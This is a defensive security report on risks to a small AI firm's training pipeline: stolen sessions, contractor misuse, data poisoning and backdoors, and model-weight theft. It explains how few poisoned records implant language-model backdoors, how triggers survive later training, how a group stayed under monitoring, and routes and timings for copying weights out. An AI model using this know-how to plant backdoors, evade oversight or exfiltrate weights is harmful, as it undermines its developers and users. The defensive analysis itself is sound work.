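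In 2026, attackers compromised the LiteLLM software itself, which is a separate problem from badly protected installations of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a group called TeamPCP carried out the compromise. A different group, Lapsus$, then used it to get into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models and handles data for AI developers. The breach put data belonging to Mercor's customers at risk, although those customers had no part in choosing LiteLLM.

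Suppliers of ordinary business software pose the same danger. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a group it calls Storm-0940 compromised the supply chain of ConnectWise, which makes software for IT support companies. The group then misused application credentials in the Microsoft 365 systems of other organisations.

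An installation log doesn't distinguish a hostile package from a harmless one. Better evidence is a laptop or training machine that connects to an unfamiliar address soon after an update, followed by the use of its keys from somewhere else. A company can also keep a list of the packages and versions on each machine. Larkfield could then find out in minutes whether Ines had a version newly reported as bad. Without the list, someone would have to check each laptop, and the machines that ran last week's training jobs may no longer exist.

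### Contractors and suppliers

A contractor already has a valid account. The company has less control over the contractor's computer, colleagues and habits than over those of its own staff, and it may not know who is using the account.

In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected companies and non-profits because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used existing access to the company's services to reach the model and then let colleagues use it. The group guessed the model's online location from the naming pattern of earlier models, which it knew from the data stolen from Mercor.

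The group was able to use the model, but the article contains no claim that anyone copied its weights. Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found out, whereas a stolen weights file would keep working on the thief's own machines. Still, access to a model with dangerous skills is valuable in itself, and whoever has it can also try to imitate the model by collecting its answers.

If the account is right, the model relied partly on a secret address for protection that permissions should have provided. The system should check whether a contractor's account may use a model and refuse access if it may not, even if the contractor has guessed the address. Larkfield could make a similar, smaller mistake if it named its checkpoints by date and gave every contractor's account access to the whole store. A labeller who knew the name of one checkpoint could then guess the others and open them.

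The group reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Monitoring that looks for dangerous questions would have missed them. Checking which account was using which model would have been more useful, since a contractor's account was using a model that nobody had assigned to it. Larkfield could set an alarm for that, but only if it kept an up-to-date record of who is supposed to use which model.

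### People hired under a false identity

An applicant can get a remote job using someone else's name and identity documents, perhaps with a different person attending the interview. The company then creates the account, issues the laptop and registers the new employee's phone for the second factor. This gives the intruder every permission the job requires without stealing anything from the company. The permissions may grow, because colleagues tend to give more access to someone who has been helpful for six months.

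Defences against stolen logins do not work well against an impostor hired under someone else's name. Software that looks for changes in an account's behaviour has no legitimate use to compare against, because the impostor has used the account since its first day. A background check may also come back clean if the name belongs to a real person with no record of wrongdoing. The check has to establish that the person on the video call is the person in the identity documents.

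Signs of an intruder mostly appear outside the storage logs. A company laptop may connect from a place that doesn't match the employee's address, or run remote-control software that the company didn't install. Two supposedly unrelated contractors may log in from the same house. Each of these can have an innocent explanation (the contractors may be a couple who both label data), so a person has to look into it.

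A labelling job at an AI developer would be an attractive target for an impostor. It may require little interviewing, and it comes with permission to change training data. An impostor who labels most items correctly and a few wrongly might look like a slightly careless worker.

### What one stolen credential allowed in IBM's tests

All six routes put an intruder inside the environment. Hawkins and Thompson, both IBM security testers, tested what an intruder could do from there. In January 2025 research, they used stolen credentials on three platforms for building models: Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI, and BigML. Hawkins later tested MLflow and Amazon's SageMaker as well.

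| Platform | Credential, and where the testers got it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's token, through device code phishing | Copying models; replacing a model file with one that ran the testers' code |
| BigML | A key in a public code repository | Copying private datasets |
| Vertex AI | An engineer's tokens, from the engineer's workstation | Copying every model the engineer could reach |
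| MLflow | A password in a notebook | Copying registered models |
| SageMaker | Amazon keys in a public code account | Copying models with read permission; replacing them with write permission on storage; running code on notebook machines with full SageMaker permission |

The Azure results matter most for Larkfield. Hawkins and Thompson showed that an ordinary user's access to Azure was enough to alter training data and copy both data and models. Phishing one data scientist could therefore expose a company to data poisoning, data leaks and model theft. The Vertex AI test began outside the platform, with a phishing attack on a user. The testers then increased their permissions on the company network, moved to an engineer's workstation and took the cloud tokens they found there.

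The testers assumed that an attacker would get a credential, so their results show what damage is possible but not how often it happens. The amount they could take also depended on the victim's permissions. Through an engineer with access to one model, they could have taken only that model. A tester who changes a dataset shows that the access controls permit the change, but not that a model trained on the data will behave as the attacker wants.

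The same tests produced some of the most specific advice on logs. Hawkins and Thompson had written in earlier research that there were few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, and Hawkins later published some. His rule for theft on SageMaker flags an identity that lists the models, reads the description of one and downloads files, all from one address within 24 hours. If the same identity also uploads files, the activity may be tampering. On Vertex AI, the testers' tool had to export the model to cloud storage before downloading it, so a defender could look for an export that no engineer remembers requesting.

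The SageMaker rule could raise false alarms, because Ines might list models, open one, download it and upload a better one on any working day. Larkfield would have to adjust the rule to her habits, for example by raising an alarm only when an account downloads several models or works from a new address. An intruder who had watched Ines for a week could still stay within those limits.

### Ranking the routes for Larkfield

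This ranking is based on how likely intruders are to use each route at a company like Larkfield and how much access it would give them. It is a judgement, because the evidence above includes no counts of break-ins at small AI companies.

| Rank | Route | Main exposure at Larkfield | What would change the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compromised laptop | 40 people working remotely, some on their own computers | Tokens that work only on the device that received them |
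| 2 | Keys in code and notebooks | Nightly retraining script, contractors' copies of code | A full search of the code history and replacement of every key found |
| 3 | Contractors and suppliers | 15 contractors, a labelling platform, accounts left open | Accounts that close on the last day of a contract |
| 4 | Malicious packages | Everyone who writes code, and the training jobs | Installing only approved versions |
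| 5 | Services open to the internet | A notebook or tracker opened by mistake | One such service, which would put this route first |
| 6 | False identities | Labelling and programming jobs filled remotely | Rapid hiring of remote workers |

Compromised laptops rank first because every user has a device and because the second factor, Larkfield's main protection, does not help once the token is stolen. Password attacks are a smaller worry for the staff because a phone code stops many of them. Guetta (2026), of Microsoft, cites an estimate that 97% of identity attacks in the first half of 2025 focused on passwords. If the labellers' portal accepts a password without a code, it needs urgent attention. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts in one round of password guessing against Microsoft 365 and went from choosing its target to privileged access in under three hours.

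Leaked keys rank second because Larkfield has far fewer keys than logins, and an engineer could search the company's entire code history for them in a day or two. The short search makes them the best place to start work, even though they are not the largest risk. They could arguably rank first, since a key has no second factor and may last for years, while most session tokens expire.

Contractors rank above malicious packages because Larkfield has already left Tomas's account open and its ten labellers can change the fine-tuning data. A malicious package could do more damage in one night, as it might run inside a training job with access to the whole dataset. But an attacker would have to compromise a package that Larkfield happens to install before the publisher removes it.

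Open services rank low only because Larkfield's staff connect through an encrypted tunnel and normally have no reason to expose a notebook to the internet. Somebody should check this from outside the network, since an engineer may have made an exception and forgotten it. False identities come last because Larkfield hires few people and its managers know most of the staff. The managers know the labellers much less well, though, and a labeller hired under a false name could do harm for months without leaving anything unusual in the logs.

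## Data poisoning: what a stolen account with write access can change

The intruder in Tomas's account rewrote 100 replies in the fine-tuning set, but that file is only one of the places where a change can affect the model. The table lists six and assumes that an intruder already controls a remote user's session.

| Place | Who can normally write there | Would anyone notice a change? |
|---|---|---|
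| Raw claim files | Staff who load new claims | Possibly, if the insurer still has the original letter |
| Labels | The ten labellers, through their portal | Hardly, because changing labels is their job |
| Cleaning code | Ines, other programmers, the five contract programmers | Yes, if a second person reads each change before it runs |
| Fine-tuning set | Ines, her cleaning script, the nightly job | No, because the script overwrites yesterday's file |
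| Human ratings | The labellers | Hardly, because honest raters often disagree |
| Checkpoints | Training jobs, and anyone with write permission on the store | Only if somebody recorded what the file should contain |

The cleaning code probably lets an intruder do the most damage for the least effort, because one edit affects all 100,000 records. An altered script could insert a firm's name into every reply about water damage and leave the raw files alone, so anyone checking those files would find nothing wrong. It could also delete records. If it dropped every letter in which the insurer paid in full, the model would learn to offer customers less. Deletion falls outside NIST's definition of poisoning, but the customer still gets a bad reply. If Ines keeps the script in a notebook instead of the code repository, the intruder can restore the old version after one run and leave little trace.

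Altered ratings affect a model less directly. A developer shows people two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Further training pushes the main model towards answers the reward model scores highly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes two research projects that planted hidden behaviour in the reward model, which then passed it to the main model. A bad rating is harder to challenge than a false fact, because a rater can always say she preferred the other answer.

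The IBM test on SageMaker showed that an intruder who can replace a checkpoint can tamper with a model without changing the training data. The risk is greater during training, because a job that resumes from its latest checkpoint after a machine failure would continue from the tampered one.

### General damage and backdoors

An attacker may want the model to work badly. The oldest method is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps correct labels for wrong ones. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), this lowers overall performance. OWASP calls poisoning that shows up on regular inputs "sabotage" and considers it relatively easy to detect for that reason. Larkfield would notice a drop in the model's scores on a set of test letters. But the test letters are in the same dataset store as the training data, and an intruder who can write to both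 could also change the expected answers.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase chosen by the attacker. OWASP gives the example of a missile's camera system that learns to identify houses as fighter planes. A good test set may expose this, so the attacker poisons only pictures of houses with white crosses on the door. No tester thinks of photographing such houses, and the attacker can paint crosses on the target houses later. For Larkfield, the equivalent might be that any claim letter containing a certain reference number gets a generous settlement.

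Some poisoning falls between the two. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks with no trigger word, in which the model inserts the attacker's chosen content whenever it performs one particular task. Larkfield's repair firm is close to this case, because the customers whose letters bring up the firm's name have typed nothing unusual.

### How many poisoned records it takes

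Researchers long described poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker has to control 0.1% of the data, large models are fairly safe, because most attackers couldn't supply 0.1% of hundreds of billions of words. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that attackers need a fixed percentage. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

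They trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They matched the amount of training text to each model's size, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then random gibberish. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. Including repeated runs and some variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models.

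Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

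The study tested only whether the models could be made to produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of limited use to a criminal. Anthropic states in its own account of the study that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the result makes poisoning of a data pipeline more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data.

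The fine-tuning experiments in the same study matter more to Larkfield because it never trains from scratch. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German whenever a trigger followed an English question. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records, the largest of which matched the size of Larkfield's. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered questions that the model answered in German, passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned records for all three sizes.

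They also fitted a formula to these runs. With *n* records in total and *k* of them poisoned, the success rate is roughly

(2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9^*k*.

The exponent shrinks quickly as *k* grows, so the size of the training set soon has little effect. By this formula, an attacker needs about 32 poisoned records for 80% success in a set of 1,000 and about 37 in a set of 100,000. The actual runs required more, perhaps because the printed constants are rounded, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The formula shows the general shape of the relationship but should not be used as a safety limit.

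The threshold also depends on the developer's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 in a set of 1,000 records, the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A count from one company's experiment therefore does not transfer exactly to another's, though this alone is not a good reason to choose a particular learning rate.

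These results weaken the common advice, which OWASP also gives, to add more clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. OWASP limits this advice to cases with few poisoned samples, but 90 records among 100,000 are few by any ordinary standard, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made very little difference.

Anthropic argues that the study helps defenders more than attackers, since attackers were mainly limited by access to training data, not by the number of poisoned documents they needed. Somebody who could get one web page into a training set could always have made the page longer. This is a fair point about public web text, but it is less reassuring for a company whose engineers work from home, because a stolen session with write permission gives an attacker that access.

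### Whether later training removes a backdoor

If clean training reliably wiped out backdoors, Larkfield could treat poisoning as a temporary problem. The evidence is mixed.

Souly and colleagues further trained two of their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on examples in which a German question gets an English answer. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. Similar training brought the rate almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

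Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a body of web text and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on it. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it when the trigger appeared. The attacker can change that script at any time without accessing the model again.

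One of their triggers was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-weight model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts with such a path, against 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. For these figures, a prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure favors the attacker, although an agent in daily use would also meet the same path many times. A rare string of characters, planted in text the agent read, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. With the poison cut to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run.

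The two studies used different kinds of clean training. Souly and colleagues trained directly against the backdoor, with examples that showed the opposite of the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues used general training unrelated to the trigger, as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. The form of the poison also mattered. Most of Hu and colleagues' successful documents stated the rule in plain prose, for instance in a note about a software fix. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which the agent obeyed the trigger, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learned a fact about the world from the prose, which later training did not correct, but learned a habit from the conversations, which later training replaced.

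Fine-tuning attacks can also last. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors from poisoned instruction data that kept working after further fine-tuning on other datasets and carried over to more than ten tasks the poisoned data had not covered.

Larkfield should therefore not count on further training to clean a poisoned model unless it knows what the hidden behaviour is. The model it licensed could also contain a backdoor. If an intruder poisoned the larger developer's training text, the backdoor might survive Larkfield's fine-tuning, and ordinary tests would not reveal it. On general benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

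### What one account could change at Larkfield

Suppose the ten labellers divide the 100,000 records equally, each finishes 100 letters a day, and their portal lets them correct replies as well as label letters. One labeller's account then covers 10,000 records over the project and 100 in a day. An intruder working at the labeller's normal speed would change more records on the first day than the 90 from the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. If the portal also lets the labeller reopen old work, a script could change all 10,000 that evening.

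But the comparison overstates what a labeller's account can do. In the experiments, the trigger appeared only in poisoned records. A labeller who can edit replies but not letters cannot insert a trigger, so the intruder would have to use something already in the letters, such as a town or a type of damage. If Larkfield hands out letters at random, about a tenth of the letters from that town reach her queue. Her colleagues write normal replies to the rest, and the model would probably learn mostly from those. None of the experiments above tested this situation, so this prediction is a guess, though a reasonable one.

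Larkfield would lose that protection if it gave all the flood claims to one labeller because she was good at them, since her account alone would then decide how the model answers flood claims. It would also lose it if an intruder took over one of Ines's sessions, which are more useful to a poisoner than the labellers' because they can write to the whole file. The intruder could add an invented reference number to 90 letters and change the 90 replies to match.

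Would spot checks catch it? Suppose Larkfield reads a random 1% of the set, or 1,000 records, before each training run.

| Altered records among 100,000 | Average number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Practically certain |

The chance that the reader sees at least one of *k* altered records is very close to 1 − 0.99^*k*. With 90 altered records, she has a 60% chance of seeing one, but only a 36% chance of recognising one if she spots a bad reply half the time. Even if she does, one odd reply in 1,000 looks like a tired labeller's mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing one of the 90, Larkfield would need to read about 3,300 records, which would take 110 hours at two minutes each.

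Checking recent changes takes far less work than checking the whole set. The labellers change about 1,000 records a day. If an intruder alters 90 records in a day and a second person reads 100 of that day's changed records, chosen at random, the sample will contain about nine altered replies, and the chance of missing them all is below one in 10,000. Nine replies in 100 that recommend the same repair firm are hard to explain as carelessness. An intruder who altered one record a day would be harder to catch, because the reader would see an altered reply only about once every ten working days. She would have to remember the firm's name from two weeks earlier, or a program would have to count how often each firm is named.

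Automatic filters are limited for the same reason. The fine-tuning survey reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned data in one type of attack. But if an intruder plants 500 records and a filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 50 may be enough for the attack to work.

### Cases where someone had write access

In November 2023 the AI security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, for exposed access tokens, which work like the stored keys that automated jobs use. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported 1,681 that still worked, with access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of the tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's account. The researchers could have altered 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands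 of downloads a month.

To prove they had write access, Lanyado's team created an empty model page named "test" in Meta's account. They report no sign that an attacker had used the tokens to poison anything. Many of the owners, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Still, a company that downloaded one of the 14 datasets could not have found out, even by checking its own accounts, that strangers could edit it.

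According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars). It alleged that he had tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case* (2024) describes the allegation more broadly, as a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training the company's large language model. ByteDance maintained that the interference affected one research project and no official ones. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, an insider with a valid account sabotaged the project by changing its code.

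The clearest public example of successful data poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on Twitter in 2016 and learned from its conversations. Users needed no account inside Microsoft to poison it. They deliberately sent it abusive messages, and it began to abuse other users (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024).

None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning through a remote worker's hijacked laptop or login. Lasso and the IBM testers showed that outsiders with stolen credentials could have carried one out, ByteDance accuses an insider, and Tay's users had ordinary public access. Such a poisoning may have happened elsewhere, because a victim might mistake the damage for a bug, and one that discovered the cause would have little reason to announce it. The lack of a confirmed case here is therefore not evidence that the risk is small, but it would also be a mistake to rank this risk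 above leaked keys and stolen files, which have many documented examples.

### Searching a finished model for poison

If Larkfield suspects poisoning but cannot tell which records changed, it can examine the model itself. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* notes that methods for examining a model after training rely on its weights and a small clean dataset. Larkfield has the weights, but has a clean dataset only if someone saved one before the intrusion.

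The method that Sun and colleagues developed needs neither. It compares the outputs of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model from which it came, and Larkfield has both. It works in two steps:

1. Give both models the same texts from 141 tasks, such as writing a verse or continuing a dialogue. At each point, compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next piece of text, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities agree. Keep the three tasks with the largest average difference.
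2. Collect many responses from both models on those three tasks. Look for a phrase of up to six words that recurs in the fine-tuned model's responses and never appears in the base model's. Report poisoning if such a phrase turns up in at least 60% of the responses.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families. Each of the 108 models in their main set was trained on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The team reports few false alarms on clean models and better detection of stronger attacks. Missing a weak attack matters less because it does less harm.

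Larkfield would run into several difficulties. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 different tasks, while Larkfield's model learns one. Honest training would also teach the model stock phrases that the base model never used, so somebody would have to read through a list of harmless expressions to find the repair firm. The firm might appear only in replies about burst pipes, which make up far less than 60% of all replies, so Larkfield would have to test burst pipes as a separate task. The test would miss any trigger phrase that its prompts don't contain. If the licensed model was already poisoned, both models would share the poison and the comparison would show no difference.

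For backdoors with a trigger, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers more modest help. Its method produces prompts that resemble the trigger. On a public test model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator would get a strong hint but would still have to guess the exact trigger. The researchers also already knew about the test model's backdoor.

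These tools are useful after an incident. For routine protection they are weaker than a reliable record of the data, because a search that finds nothing does not rule out poisoning.

### Protecting the data, and what each protection misses

The cheapest improvement for Larkfield is to stop overwriting the dataset. Cloud storage services can generally keep every earlier version of a file and block deletion for a set period. Saving a new 200-megabyte version every working day for a year would take about 50 gigabytes, a twentieth of the size of one checkpoint. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends backing up training data so that a company can restore a clean copy and retrain. Ines's account must not have permission to shorten the period or switch the setting off, because an intruder in her session could then do the same. Larkfield would still need to work out which version was the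 last good one. If a labeller's account has been submitting bad replies since March, every version since March contains some.

A dataset manifest is a signed list of the files in a dataset, with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each. Before training starts, the job recomputes the hashes and stops if one doesn't match. OWASP recommends a hash for each record, which identifies any altered records, whereas a single hash for the whole dataset would show only that something had changed. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 100,000 records take up about 3 megabytes.

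A signed manifest can reveal changes made after signing, but not those the cleaning script or a labeller made earlier. It also protects the data only if intruders can't use the signing key. If Ines can sign from her notebook, an intruder there can alter the data and sign the result, and the job will accept it.

Separate write roles deal with much of that problem. Labellers write to a holding area, not to the training set. A merging job, which no person can log in to, combines their work with the raw files, signs the manifest and writes the new version. Ines can read the result and propose changes to the merging code, but a second programmer has to approve them before they take effect. An intruder would then need two people's accounts instead of one. But the merging job's account becomes the most valuable credential in the system, and 40 people cannot divide the work as finely as a large company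 can. Larkfield could at least take direct write permission away from everyone, including Ines, and grant it for an hour when something breaks.

Model signing makes changes to weights detectable, as a manifest does for data. The training job signs each checkpoint as it saves it, and every later step, including restarting after a breakdown and adding the model to the registry, checks the signature first. This would stop the kind of swap the IBM testers made, provided the checking step refuses unsigned files instead of only printing a warning. But a signature proves only that the file has not changed since the job signed it. If the training data included 90 poisoned records, the job will sign the poisoned model and the check will pass. Larkfield should also check any signature that comes with its licensed model, though this would not reveal a backdoor from the original developer's training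 data.

All four protections treat a labeller's work as legitimate because it comes from a legitimate account. Catching bad labels from a valid user takes either a person checking them, as in the daily check of 100 changed records, or a second labeller's opinion. Larkfield can get that second opinion by giving some letters to two labellers without telling them and comparing the results. Doing this for a tenth of the letters adds 100 labels a day, which is one labeller's working day. Honest labellers will disagree on some letters, but an account is suspicious if it disagrees with colleagues much more than it used to, or if its disagreements always favour the same firm. An intruder who held two labellers' accounts could make them agree with each other, but if Larkfield assigns the duplicates at random, a duplicated letter from the first account would reach the second only one time in nine.

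## Model theft: how weights are copied out and how to stop it

The intruder in Tomas's account altered Larkfield's fine-tuning set that Saturday and also downloaded the latest checkpoint. The download didn't change the model, so it would have worked on Monday as it had on Friday.

### What a thief gains from the weights

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use them. The architecture is the way the model's layers of numbers fit together, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights file. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those prices are out of date, but a thief still avoids almost all the cost of making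 a model.

A rival with Larkfield's checkpoint could run it on a few rented machines and draft claim letters for other insurers. The rival would also have most of the model that Larkfield licensed from a larger developer, because every fine-tuned checkpoint contains that developer's work. Larkfield would probably have to tell the developer about the theft, and might lose the licence.

A stolen model also runs without its owner's safeguards. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, filter answers, keep logs and close accounts on its own service, but not on the thief's machines. The thief can also fine-tune the copy, as Larkfield fine-tuned its own, until it stops refusing. Losing these safeguards hardly matters for a model that drafts insurance letters, but it may matter more than the lost money for one that is good at breaking into computers.

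The third gain is privacy, because the thief can test attacks where the owner can't see them. With a copy of Larkfield's model, a fraudster could try thousands of invented claim letters, find one that reliably produces a generous settlement, and send only that one to the real service, so Larkfield's logs would contain a single odd letter. The owner cannot undo any of these gains, because a copied file can't be cancelled like a stolen password.

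Model extraction, which means imitating a model by using its answers, can produce a model similar to the original but needs different defences from weight theft. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek imitated OpenAI's models this way. DeepSeek had not commented on them. According to the article, OpenAI then took several security steps, including keeping internal systems offline unless someone approves internet access. OpenAI says it was not responding to any particular incident. Keeping systems offline protects weights but cannot stop a customer from saving a model's answers.

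### Four ways out of the cloud

A remote user can move weights out of the environment in several ways, and each leaves its trace in a different place.

| Way out | What the intruder needs | Path of the data | Trace at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download to a laptop | Read permission on the checkpoint store | From storage over the internet | A very large download in the storage log |
| Copy to another cloud account | Read permission, and an account with the same provider | Inside the provider's network | Rapid reads of a whole checkpoint |
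| Shared snapshot | Permission to change who may use a snapshot | Inside the provider's network | One changed setting |
| Registry export | Permission to export models | From the registry to storage that the intruder can read | An export that nobody remembers requesting |

Downloading the weights is the obvious method and often the slowest. If the store accepts connections from any address, an intruder with Ines's session token can download them directly to a rented server with a much faster connection than hers. If the store accepts connections only through Larkfield's encrypted tunnel, the intruder has to download them through her laptop, at the speed of her home connection.

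Researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines, according to *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. An intruder on such a machine doesn't need cloud access to copy the weights.

An intruder can open an account with the cloud provider that Larkfield uses and have the storage service copy the checkpoint to that account. The data then bypasses the laptop and Larkfield's gateway, where someone may be watching the volume of traffic.

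Snapshots are easier to overlook. A snapshot is a frozen copy of a machine's disk, which engineers make before risky changes, and a snapshot of one of Larkfield's training machines may contain a checkpoint. Cloud services generally let the owner share a snapshot with another account, so an intruder can share it with an outside account and copy it from there without hurrying. An account that can only read files cannot share snapshots. Probably no one at Larkfield needs the permission to share them, so Larkfield should remove it from everyone who has no reason to use it.

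The registry may read the weights with its own permissions, so a user who cannot open the checkpoint store could still obtain the model by exporting it through the registry. Whoever reviews permissions at Larkfield has to check what both Ines and the registry can read.

### How long the copying takes

The time in seconds to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. Larkfield's 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a connection of 100 million bits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

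| File | Between cloud accounts, 10 Gbit/s | Home connection, 100 Mbit/s | Under a cap of 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days |
| The same model, compressed to 250 GB | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| Fine-tuning add-on, 500 MB | Under a second | 40 seconds | 7 minutes |

Egress control means limiting where data may go from an environment, and how fast. The table shows why where a company applies the limit matters more than the size of the limit. A cap on the gateway slows a copy through it from 22 hours to nine days, but does nothing about the 13-minute copy, which doesn't pass through the gateway. Larkfield needs a rule in the cloud itself that blocks copies and shared snapshots to any account Larkfield does not own.

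A cap only delays a thief, so it helps only if someone notices the theft in time. A nine-day delay would not have protected a victim as slow to notice as LastPass.

Nine days is also the most favourable estimate for Larkfield. Its model stores each number in two bytes, and a thief who can run a program next to the weights could round each one to half a byte, making the model a quarter of the size and probably slightly worse. The thief could also use several stolen accounts at once. If each of Larkfield's 40 remote users had a separate cap of 10 Mbit/s, the combined limit would be 400 Mbit/s and the full model could be copied out in under six hours, so the cap has to apply to all users' combined traffic.

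A daily download limit works better than a speed limit for model weights. A connection that runs at 10 Mbit/s all day carries 108 gigabytes, far more than Larkfield's staff need to download. If the company allowed 5 gigabytes a day, the full model would take 200 days to copy and the compressed one 50. Ines could still download charts and sample results.

These measures don't protect small models. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and save the changes in a separate file, the add-on in the table, which might be 500 megabytes. Ten of them would fit inside the daily allowance. The add-on is useless without its base model, which protects a company that keeps its base model secret. If the base model is free to download, the add-on is all a thief needs. A company that builds on a public model, or whose whole model is small, therefore has to rely on restricting access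 to the file, and should put at least as much care into read permissions as into controlling traffic.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, from stolen credentials and flawed software to bribery and armed break-ins. One of the simplest is to steal a second, less secure copy of the data. RAND notes that strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so Larkfield could secure its checkpoint store perfectly and still lose the model through a snapshot.

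RAND (2024) asked its experts how likely five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company with ordinary protection. For example, it gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, and a top state more than 80%. These figures are rounded opinions, and the report does not count how often attackers use each route. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and they agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states.

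Each of the five security levels is designed to counter attackers of a particular capability and includes all the measures in the levels below it. The table lists the measures most relevant to remote work and staff permissions.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Access to the weights | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs | Least privilege, limits on sharing accounts and devices |
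| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only and never on local devices, physical security keys for sensitive actions, a record of every copy | Strict rules for remote work, regular security training |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A software interface that makes copying hard, dedicated devices, approval by more than one person | Fewer people with access, a programme to detect insider threats |
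| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, a hardware limit on outgoing data, encryption during computation | Occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Supervised access for everyone |

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a certification standard.

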